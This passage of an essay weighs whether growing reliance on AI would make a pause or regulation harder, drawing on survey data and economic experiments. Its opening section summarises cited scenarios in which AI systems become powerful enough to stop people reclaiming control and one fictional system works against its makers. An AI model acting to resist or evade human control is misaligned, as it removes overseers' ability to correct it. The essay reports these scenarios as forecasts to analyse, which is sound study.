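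She also expects people to keep forgetting what once alarmed them. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, used to seem like an important warning sign. Now people often can't tell whether an AI wrote something, and this no longer alarms them.

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined reliance on a larger scale. In his scenario, AI systems gradually take over much of the work of companies and governments while pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes. The public senses that something is wrong, but its pushes for reform are poorly directed. Some states "put on the brakes" and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether things are going badly. Eventually so much depends on automated systems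 that many of them could fail together, and reducing that dependence "might itself be very expensive".

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI, and neither depends on voters liking AI. First, people would have no comparably efficient way to get the work done, so opting out would be a difficult coordination problem. Second, by the time they realized things were going badly, the AI systems might be powerful enough to stop them.

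Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people who avoid AI to miss out on more as it takes over more of a society's culture and conversation. They think parts of life may become as hard to manage without AI as the legal system is without a lawyer. They also expect the benefits of AI to companies, states and individuals to grow over time. Limits on AI often mean giving up some of those benefits, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits.

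Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about governments' dependence on citizens, rather than citizens' dependence on AI. Governments have to listen to citizens partly because they need taxes, labor and military service from them. If AI supplied the revenue, labor and military force instead, a government could ignore the public. Voters who wanted to keep AI would then have as little influence as voters who wanted to limit it. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but think limits on AI's influence will mostly delay the problem.

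*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Because the scenarios assume this, they are not evidence that progress can't be interrupted.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the public mostly opposes AI but fails to stop it. By July 2027, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend, but only 25% approve of the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, and 60% disapprove. In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. A massive backlash follows, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using the system, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. China then offers a treaty to pause, and most Americans favor talks, but the President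 refuses because the United States is winning. A summary of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, describes both countries as pursuing full automation "over public objections".

AI 2027 does depict dependence on AI, but among officials. By December 2027 many senior officials talk to the most advanced AI for hours a day, and losing it would feel like having no laptop and "being abandoned by your best friend". By then the President has turned down the treaty. Public resistance fades only in 2028, when AI systems manage mass job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. These details come from a story, and AI 2027 describes its forecasts as much less certain after 2026.

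### Which arguments need the public to lose something

| Why a later pause could be harder | Would a pause take away something people already have? |
|---|---|
| Companies would have more profit to protect | No |
| Small groups could do secret research | No |
| Leading companies would misjudge the risk | No |
| Society would have changed unpredictably | Perhaps, depending on the changes |
| More people would own shares in AI companies | Yes, but they would lose savings, not AI |
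| Users would feel warmer toward AI | No |
| Firms and states would have no efficient alternative to AI | Only if the limit covered systems already in use |
| People without AI would miss out on more of daily life | Only if the limit covered systems already in use |
| A rival country would be close behind | No |

Most of these arguments would hold even if no one objected to losing access to chatbots. A survey showing that heavy users support a pause would be evidence against Elmore's argument but not against most of Dickens's.

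Waiting might even make a pause easier for users to accept. If development paused at human level, they would keep human-level AI, which is far more capable than the AI they would have had if development had stopped in 2023. They might still oppose the pause if they expected much more from the next generation.

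## What surveys show about AI users and about opinion as use has grown

If Elmore is right that people become less willing to limit AI once they find uses for it, frequent users should want fewer limits than non-users, and support for limits should fall as use spreads. In American surveys, frequent users are far more hopeful about AI than non-users and perhaps slightly less eager for regulation. But support for limits has stayed high as use has grown, and on some questions it has risen.

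Since frequent use is not the same as dependence, the surveys are only a rough test of what dependence does.

### What users and non-users think about regulation

The most detailed comparison comes from a survey of 1,320 American citizens that ran from June 16 to July 19, 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes the main findings. The survey asked people how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. It also asked what impact they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. Annenberg's topline report breaks the answers down by use:

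| Use of AI in the past month | Too little regulation | About right | Too much | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% | 54% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% | 40% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% | 29% |

Nearly two-thirds of heavy users wanted more regulation, and they were the group least likely to think the government had gone too far. They differed from non-users mainly in being more content with the existing level of regulation. Because the existing rules were light, this gives some support to the view that dependence protects AI. The Next Web (2026) said the federal government had failed to produce a coherent framework for AI.

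The 8-point gap between heavy users and non-users on "too little" could be due to chance, since with 483 heavy users and 253 non-users the margin of error on the gap is roughly 9 points. The gap on "about right", 29% against 15%, is too large to dismiss as chance.

Heavy users were also much less pessimistic about AI's impact on the country, and this difference remained after Annenberg controlled for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. But about 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm privacy and data security, the same share as light users and almost the same as non-users, and they opposed local data centers about as much as everyone else did. A person can think AI will be good for the country and still want the government to stop companies from misusing their data.

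Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026, and found that daily AI users were about as likely as other adults to be worried about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of all adults described themselves as worried, as did 48% of daily users. Daily users made up 27% of adults, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried.

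In the same survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. About 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool. Even if all of the remaining 28% wanted strict regulation, the other 31% of adults who wanted it must have been users, which amounts to more than four in ten users. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, although the researchers adjusted the results to match the population.

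Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 American adults in April and May 2026 and found that daily users wanted regulation too, which surprised the researchers. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the whole sample wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support was high across party lines and among people with the most positive views of AI. This right would restrict hospitals and public agencies, not anyone's own chatbot, so a daily user could support it without giving anything up.

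Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 American adults online from May 27 to 30, 2026, for the network, a forum whose awards gala sponsors include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

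One question asked whose judgment people would trust more on regulating AI, the chief executive of an AI company or their member of Congress. Among all adults, 26% chose the executive, 34% chose Congress and 40% were not sure. Among the heaviest users, 34% also chose Congress, but 44% chose the executive and far fewer were unsure. This could matter in a political fight, because Culpepper and Thelen's theory depends on users siding with the company against the government. But an AI company's chief executive might favor regulation, so trusting the executive's judgment more is not the same as wanting fewer rules.

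### What else predicts support for regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI "requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was strong in all seven countries. It was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, and it rose with age, education and income. Gender, occupation, political ideology, trust in technology firms and trust in government made no clear difference.

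Frequency of use was not among the predictors. But people with more education are more likely to use AI, and people who know a lot about AI probably are too. If these groups also favor regulation more, many users will favor it for reasons unrelated to their use.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of imaginary policies that differed in their aims and in who would be in charge. They chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among those who expected AI to affect them personally. This fits the idea that people who rely on something want it to be safe, but "affected" could equally mean losing a job to AI.

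*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered the European Union's planned rules adequate. The survey recorded whether people had read about AI, discussed it or searched for information on it, but not whether they used it.

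### What users think about slowing down or banning AI

People can want more regulation without wanting a pause in AI development, but pollsters rarely break down support for a pause by how often respondents use AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, reports results by party, age and gender, but not by AI use.

The closest thing to such a breakdown comes from a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, which Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They measured support for a slowdown by averaging people's answers to three statements, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". They measured support for bans by averaging answers about three proposed bans: on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on developing sentient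 AI. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

People with more exposure to AI were somewhat less supportive of a slowdown and of bans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.21 for a slowdown and −0.12 for bans, which means exposure accounts for only about 4% and 1% of the variation in support. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income, education, race and politics, exposure still predicted less support for a slowdown but no longer predicted support for bans.

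Exposure mattered less for the proposed bans than for a slowdown, even though bans are the harsher measure. The bans covered AI that did not yet exist, so they would not have taken anything from current users. A slowdown in "AI development" is vaguer, and some people may have thought it would affect products they already used. That would fit loss aversion, though the difference is small and could have other causes.

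The measure of exposure is also crude. It combined how often people encountered AI systems with how often they came across news or stories about AI, so someone who often read about AI but had never used a chatbot could score fairly high. ChatGPT was only about six months old when the survey began, so few people could have come to rely on it for their work.

Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions far better than exposure did. Its correlation was 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans. People with more exposure to AI technologies tended to trust them more (a correlation of 0.49), and people who trusted them more tended to support a slowdown less (−0.46). If trust alone linked exposure to support for a slowdown, the correlation between the two would be about −0.23 (0.49 × −0.46), close to the actual −0.21. So among people who trusted AI equally, exposure had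 almost no relation to support for a slowdown.

Using AI might build trust and so weaken support for a slowdown, much as Elmore expects, or people who already trusted AI might have been quicker to try it. Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their data fit both explanations.

In a later survey, people who used AI tools more often were more likely to oppose a ban, but the ban covered only AI that could have experiences of its own, such as seeing, hearing or feeling pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey of 825 American adults, conducted in May 2024. Overall, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. More frequent users were also more likely to want developers to build them. Both differences between more and less frequent users remained after accounting for age, gender, religiosity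 and politics. Each person saw only seven of fourteen statements, so only about half answered the question about a ban.

This question is too narrow to tell us much about an AI pause. The typical respondent put the chance that any existing AI had subjective experience at 5%, so most people were judging a ban on something they thought did not exist. A company could comply with the ban and still make its models better at programming every year. Someone might also oppose the ban out of sympathy for such AI. Heavier users were more likely to say that AI with subjective experience should have legal protection, respect and care, and they saw it as less dangerous, but they could hold these views without depending on ChatGPT.

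Users can also accept some kinds of AI and not others, so people who like what AI does for them may still want governments to keep it out of weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that people more familiar with AI were more supportive of using self-driving vehicles and AI in surgery and cyber defense, but not of autonomous weapons. About 65% of respondents had little or no experience with AI.

### How opinion has changed as use has grown

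Polls on the pace of AI development have asked different questions of different groups, so their results are hard to read as a trend. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,001 American voters. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In September 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

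The questions differ, so the apparent fall of 8 points may not reflect a change in opinion. People can think the pace is too fast without wanting a slowdown, and those who like the current pace have no obvious answer when asked to choose between slowing down and speeding up. Polls taken within a few months of each other in 2026 also vary by about as much. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, the share was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the overall figure must have been lower. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January poll that asked registered voters about the "use" of AI instead of its development.

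| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Too fast, or slow down | Too slow, or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Vox | 2023 | Slowing down or speeding up development | 72% | 8% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | Pace of AI's use in the United States | about 60% | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Pace of AI's advance | about 67% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | Pace of AI's advance | 71% | 2% |
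| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | Pace of AI's development | 64% | 8% |

These polls show only that a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast, both when few people used chatbots and when about half of adults did.

Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to how opinion has changed as use has grown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults from March 19 to 23, 2026. Since April 2025, the share who said they had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27%, and the share who had used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51%. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. That last rise is not much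 bigger than the poll's 3.3-point margin of error, but one would expect a fall if new users were turning against regulation.

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. About 48% used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Worry rose most among liberals and among voters under 30, by 13 points in each group. Voters under 30 were also three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly.

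The Rutgers researchers found a sharper change in anger. In their late 2024 survey of 4,767 American adults, 19% said they were angry about AI and 50% had used a major AI tool. By August 2026, those shares had risen to 30% and 72%. Angry people may be more likely to protest or to vote on an issue, but the researchers did not report how many of the angry people were users.

A Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026 (SSRS, 2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021. However, the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026), and this difference in wording could account for some of the change.

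Opinion has not always moved in the same direction. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that the share of voters who thought AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America rose from 35% in June 2023 to 48% in July 2025, then fell to 39% in March 2026. The share who thought they were bad fell from 34% to 28%, then rose to 39%. Most of the gain in favorable opinion was lost within eight months, even though people were using AI more than ever, so the rise up to July 2025 does not show that Americans warm to AI as they get used to it.

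In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell soon after ChatGPT's release. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the release, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked whether AI would be acceptable in seven decision-making situations. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell clearly in four of the seven situations.

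The Swiss survey was about letting AI make decisions, which is different from using a chatbot. The Rutgers researchers found the same distinction in the United States, where fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job application or parole without human supervision. Someone who uses a chatbot to improve a job application may still be angry if another AI rejects it.

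Most of these polls survey different people each time, but Annenberg went back to the same people. Of the 1,330 adults it surveyed in February and March 2026, 1,241 answered again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact fell from 42% to 39%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

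But this survey provides little evidence about what happens when use grows, because reported use fell. The share who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month dropped from 38% to 34%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Some people may have used it less in the summer, when they were away from work or school.

Politics also moved opinion. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, the figures had nearly reversed, to 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal in confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Since 2024, the share lacking confidence had risen by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and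 fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Because the two parties moved in opposite directions, the change of president is a much likelier explanation than chatbot use.

### How users can want fewer limits while the public wants more

Users want fewer limits than non-users, and more people are becoming users, yet the public as a whole wants more limits. A small example with invented numbers shows that all three can be true at once.

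Suppose 40 of a town's 100 adults use AI. Half of the users and 70% of the non-users want stricter limits, or 62 people in all. A few years later, 60 people use AI. The table shows three things that could have happened in the meantime.

| | Users who want limits | Non-users who want limits | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 of 40 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 62 of 100 |
| New users come to think like old users | 30 of 60 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 58 of 100 |
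| The same, but a scandal makes both groups 10 points keener on limits | 36 of 60 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 68 of 100 |
| Nobody changes their mind | 30 of 60 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 62 of 100 |

If people who start using AI come to think like other users, support for limits falls from 62 to 58 percent. If a scandal also makes everyone more worried, support instead rises to 68 percent, even though it is still 20 points lower among users than non-users. Adoption still lowers support in this case, because the scandal alone would have raised it to 72 percent.

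In the last row, the 20 people who started using AI were already less worried than other non-users. Ten of them wanted limits when they started, and the same ten still do. Their leaving the non-user group raises the share of non-users who want limits from 70% to 80%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A pollster who saw only this rise might say that non-users had hardened their views.

Real polls show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In polls described in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 1,121 American adults in August 2025 and 1,090 in November were asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. In November, 31% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives thought it would make society worse, compared with 65% of those who never used it. Between August and November, the share of daily users grew from 19% to 21%, and the share who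 never used AI fell from 42% to 38%.

If each group had kept its August views, this growth in use would have caused a drop of a little under one percentage point in the share of all adults who expected AI to make society worse. The share instead rose from 51% to 54%, though NORC considered this change too small to call a shift in opinion. Still, the calculation shows that growth in use has little effect on overall opinion over a few months, even when users and non-users disagree as sharply as they do here, and a single bad news story could easily outweigh that effect.

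### Why these surveys can't show that use changes opinion

A selection effect is a difference between users and non-users that existed before anyone in either group used AI. Suppose two sisters hear about ChatGPT. One is curious and signs up. The other doesn't trust technology companies with her data and stays away. Two years later, a pollster finds that the sister who uses ChatGPT wants fewer limits on AI than the one who doesn't. The sisters disagreed from the start, so the poll doesn't show that using ChatGPT changed her mind.

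There is good evidence that people sort themselves in this way. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who did not use chatbots why they didn't. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and the next most common major reasons were concerns about data privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next year. People who avoid chatbots out of distrust would probably want stricter rules even if they used them.

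Selection can also hide an effect of AI use on opinion. According to NORC, 78% of Americans with a college degree used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, compared with 50% of those with a high school education or less. Lundgren and Tallberg found that educated people favor regulation more. If using AI reduced support for regulation, the effect might not show up in a survey, because the people most likely to use AI already favored regulation more.

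Age further complicates the comparison because survey findings on young people's views conflict. Gottfried and colleagues found adults under 30 more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society. But the AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Because young adults use AI most, their views would make users as a group look more worried in the first survey and less worried in the second.

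Researchers try to deal with selection by comparing users and non-users who are alike in other ways, as Annenberg did. This helps, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. Annenberg did not adjust for curiosity or for whether someone's job involves computers, and both could affect people's use of AI and their opinions. The right variables to adjust for are also not obvious. If using AI builds trust and trust reduces support for limits, then adjusting for trust, as Bullock and colleagues did in part of their analysis, removes some of the effect of AI use on that support.

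Opinion could also affect use. A woman who reads a reassuring article about AI may worry less and then download a chatbot. Following the same people over time can show which change came first, but it can't rule out a third cause. If a man's employer gives him an AI assistant and then lays off half his department, he will probably use AI more and like it less, though the layoffs would explain his new opinion better than the assistant would.

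People who are required to use AI could make a better comparison group than people who choose to use it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. But firms that require AI differ from other firms, and their employees may have chosen them partly for that reason. To isolate the effect of use on opinion, a researcher would need access to AI to be assigned nearly at random.

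Polls that track opinion over time have a different weakness, which is that they can't isolate the effect of AI use. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans used AI more, but they also heard about layoffs, lawsuits, data centers and warnings from AI companies. Support for limits might have grown much faster if fewer people had found AI useful, so rising concern does not prove that dependence has no effect.

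Even so, the Annenberg figures allow a rough estimate of how much using AI could change opinion. If use explained the whole gap between heavy users and everyone else, and every American became a heavy user, the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI would fall from 68% to 63%. By the same reasoning, daily use by everyone would change people's general outlook much more, lowering NORC's figure for the share who expect AI to make society worse from 54% to 31%. So even if heavy use became widespread, Americans might be optimistic about AI and still want more rules for it.

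This estimate would be too low if selection hides part of the effect, or if people who have relied on AI for ten years feel differently from those who have used it heavily for one or two. It also concerns regulation in general, not the withdrawal of a system that people already use.

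## Trade-off questions and experiments on giving AI up

People can tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI more without giving anything up. Asking what they would give up in return is a harder test of their support. Some pollsters have made voters choose between policies, or weigh stricter rules against losing the lead to China. Economists have asked AI users how much money they would want in exchange for going without it for a month. One group of researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, then asked them what the government should do about AI.

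### Safety requirements, a ban or no regulation

For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies in an online poll on June 10 and 11, 2026. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules, and people who used AI illegally would bear all the responsibility. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including some to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control. Under a "ban", building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal until research had proved that they would be safe.

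| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban amounts to a development pause, so in effect 63% of voters preferred a pause to no regulation, as did 56% of Republicans. But at least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the pause over no regulation but not over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute itself reads the result more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

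The name of a policy seems to matter too. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, which amounts to a conditional pause. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with that statement and chosen guardrails over the ban. Some may have thought that AI smarter than humans was a long way off, and that a ban on anything stronger than today's systems therefore went too far. Others may have agreed with the statement simply because it sounded sensible and came with no alternative.

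Voters' views on data centers shifted in the same way. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred no data center. That fell to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, including job protections such as retraining. Many people who appear to want a technology stopped will accept it with rules if given that option.

Other polls found the same preference for a middle option. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reported an earlier poll in which 80% chose mandatory safety measures from four options that ranged from pausing AI to letting companies develop it freely. Minderoo (2026) reported that Australians also liked a balanced approach best, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal rules.

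The institute says its main questions presented regulation together with the counterargument. But these three choices mention no drawbacks, such as slower products or higher prices, while the guardrails option mentions bioweapons. Some of the poll's other questions did state the objections. After reading that a formal safety review could create red tape and slow innovation, 65% supported one and 19% opposed it. After reading that government testing could slow American AI development, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it.

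### Losing the lead to China

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, most voters had told the firm they favored regulation even if it made American companies less competitive, although most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

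CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, 2026, that did not make respondents choose between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down as well, or if the American lead was large enough to give up some of it.

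People who reject a complete stop to AI development could still accept a pause. Someone who hopes AI will lead to new medical treatments, as many in the CBS poll did, could accept two years without stronger models but not a permanent stop.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters about a softer version of the trade-off, without stating that caution would mean losing America's lead. About 80% preferred to develop AI carefully to manage the risks, while 20% preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a later poll for the network, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

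The two Fox polls had conflicting results for young people, who use AI the most. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favor the careful approach. In May, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the oldest voters. If heavy use made people hostile to limits, young voters should have leaned the same way in both polls.

People can also find the case against AI regulation convincing and still support it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults. They were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals in Congress to regulate AI.

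All of these losses would fall on the country. A voter could accept losing America's lead over China without any immediate change to her own use of AI, and none of the polls asked her to give up her chatbot. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how voters would react to losing access to AI tools they already use. They are better evidence of how voters would react to a pause, which would also leave those tools in place, though a pollster could make that question harder by asking whether respondents would accept having only today's version for five years.

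### What users would want to be paid

Economists measure how much people value something they already have by finding the smallest payment they would take to give it up, known as their willingness to accept. The method suits free products because their price doesn't show how much users value them. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored using this method to value digital goods on a large scale.

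Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the share of people who would accept any given amount. They then calculated the mean willingness to accept and the median, which is the sum that half of people would accept.

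The median was $11.48, and the mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority of users value AI very highly. For example, if five users would accept $1, $5, $11, $100 and $500, the median is $11 but the mean is $123.40.

To estimate the value to the whole country, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by the number of adult users under 65 and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

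Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion, with a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from the higher value per user, $19 billion from the growth in users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to users at $183 billion in July 2026. The total had grown since March because more people were using AI. The value per user had fallen slightly, perhaps because people who started that spring cared less about AI than those who started earlier. AI use therefore spread in those months without the average user becoming more dependent on it.

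A politician who looked only at the consumer surplus from AI would badly overestimate how many voters would miss it, because surplus adds up dollars rather than people. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that put the surplus at $97 billion for 2024. Yet in a small survey that December, the typical user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents. Even in March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about the price of a lunch.

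At the other end of the curve, about 12% of users refused to give up AI even for $500, which looks more like the dependence that people worry about. If the sample is typical, that is roughly 14 million people, or about 7% of American adults under 65. They are too few to win an election, but unlike Olson's casual users, they have enough at stake to protest, donate or change their vote. Frequent use was the best predictor of how much people valued AI, and people who used it at work also valued it more. People who used several AI tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one.

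These figures have several weaknesses. Nobody paid the users, and people do not always do what they say they would for money. Some of the same economists were stricter in an earlier study of smartphone cameras, sealing winning participants' lenses with tape that would break if peeled off. A month is also short enough that an accountant could postpone her AI-assisted work, which she could not do if AI disappeared for good. The survey measured what AI was worth to people personally, so it missed some of the dependence of firms and governments.

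The question is also about losing AI that people already have. To study a pause, researchers could ask how much people would want to be paid to keep using today's models but go without next year's. Loss aversion suggests that most people would ask for less than they would to give up today's models, but no one seems to have tested this.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists have gone further with social media by paying people to quit and measuring the effects. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited Facebook users in the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked how much money each user would want to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, with real money at stake. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly selected some of the users who had asked for less than $102 and paid them $102 each to deactivate.

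The people who quit Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized, and were slightly happier. Afterward, they used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group, and the payment they wanted for another four weeks off had fallen by up to 14%.

The Facebook trial suggests that people can fear losing a product somewhat more than they end up missing it. If the same is true of AI, opposition to withdrawing it could be strongest beforehand and fade later. But the pattern may not hold for AI used at work, because a programmer who loses her coding assistant still has the same deadline, whereas someone who quits Facebook can watch television instead. The trial also left out the users who had asked for the most money to quit, who are the most likely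 to protest.

The typical Facebook user asked for about nine times as much to give up the site as the typical AI user asked for in 2026 to give up AI. The comparison is rough, because the Facebook study offered real money and recruited people who spent a fair amount of time on the site. Yet Facebook was the technology company Americans trusted least in 2018. People can want a lot of money to give up a product without wanting to defend the company behind it.

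### When people want everyone to quit

Someone might want $50 to leave a social network she doesn't like much, just because she doesn't want to be the only one of her friends who isn't on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of both the student and most other students at the same university. In that case, the average user would pay $28 to have TikTok deactivated and $10 to have Instagram deactivated.

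A standard estimate of consumer surplus would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although much of it reflects the harm of being left out. The $172 billion estimate for AI has the same problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up AI while everyone else kept it, so their estimate includes any fear of falling behind.

AI could be a collective trap wherever people use it to compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot saves a student time worth $30 a month. If she stopped using it and her classmates didn't, her grades would slip compared with theirs, which she would pay $50 to avoid. She would want $80 to quit alone. She also thinks employers trust her degree less because everyone at her university uses AI, a loss she values at $45. If everyone quit, she would lose the $30 and get back the $45, so she would pay up to $15 for a ban across the university. If the damage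 to her degree were only $10, she would want $20 to accept the ban, and there would be no trap.

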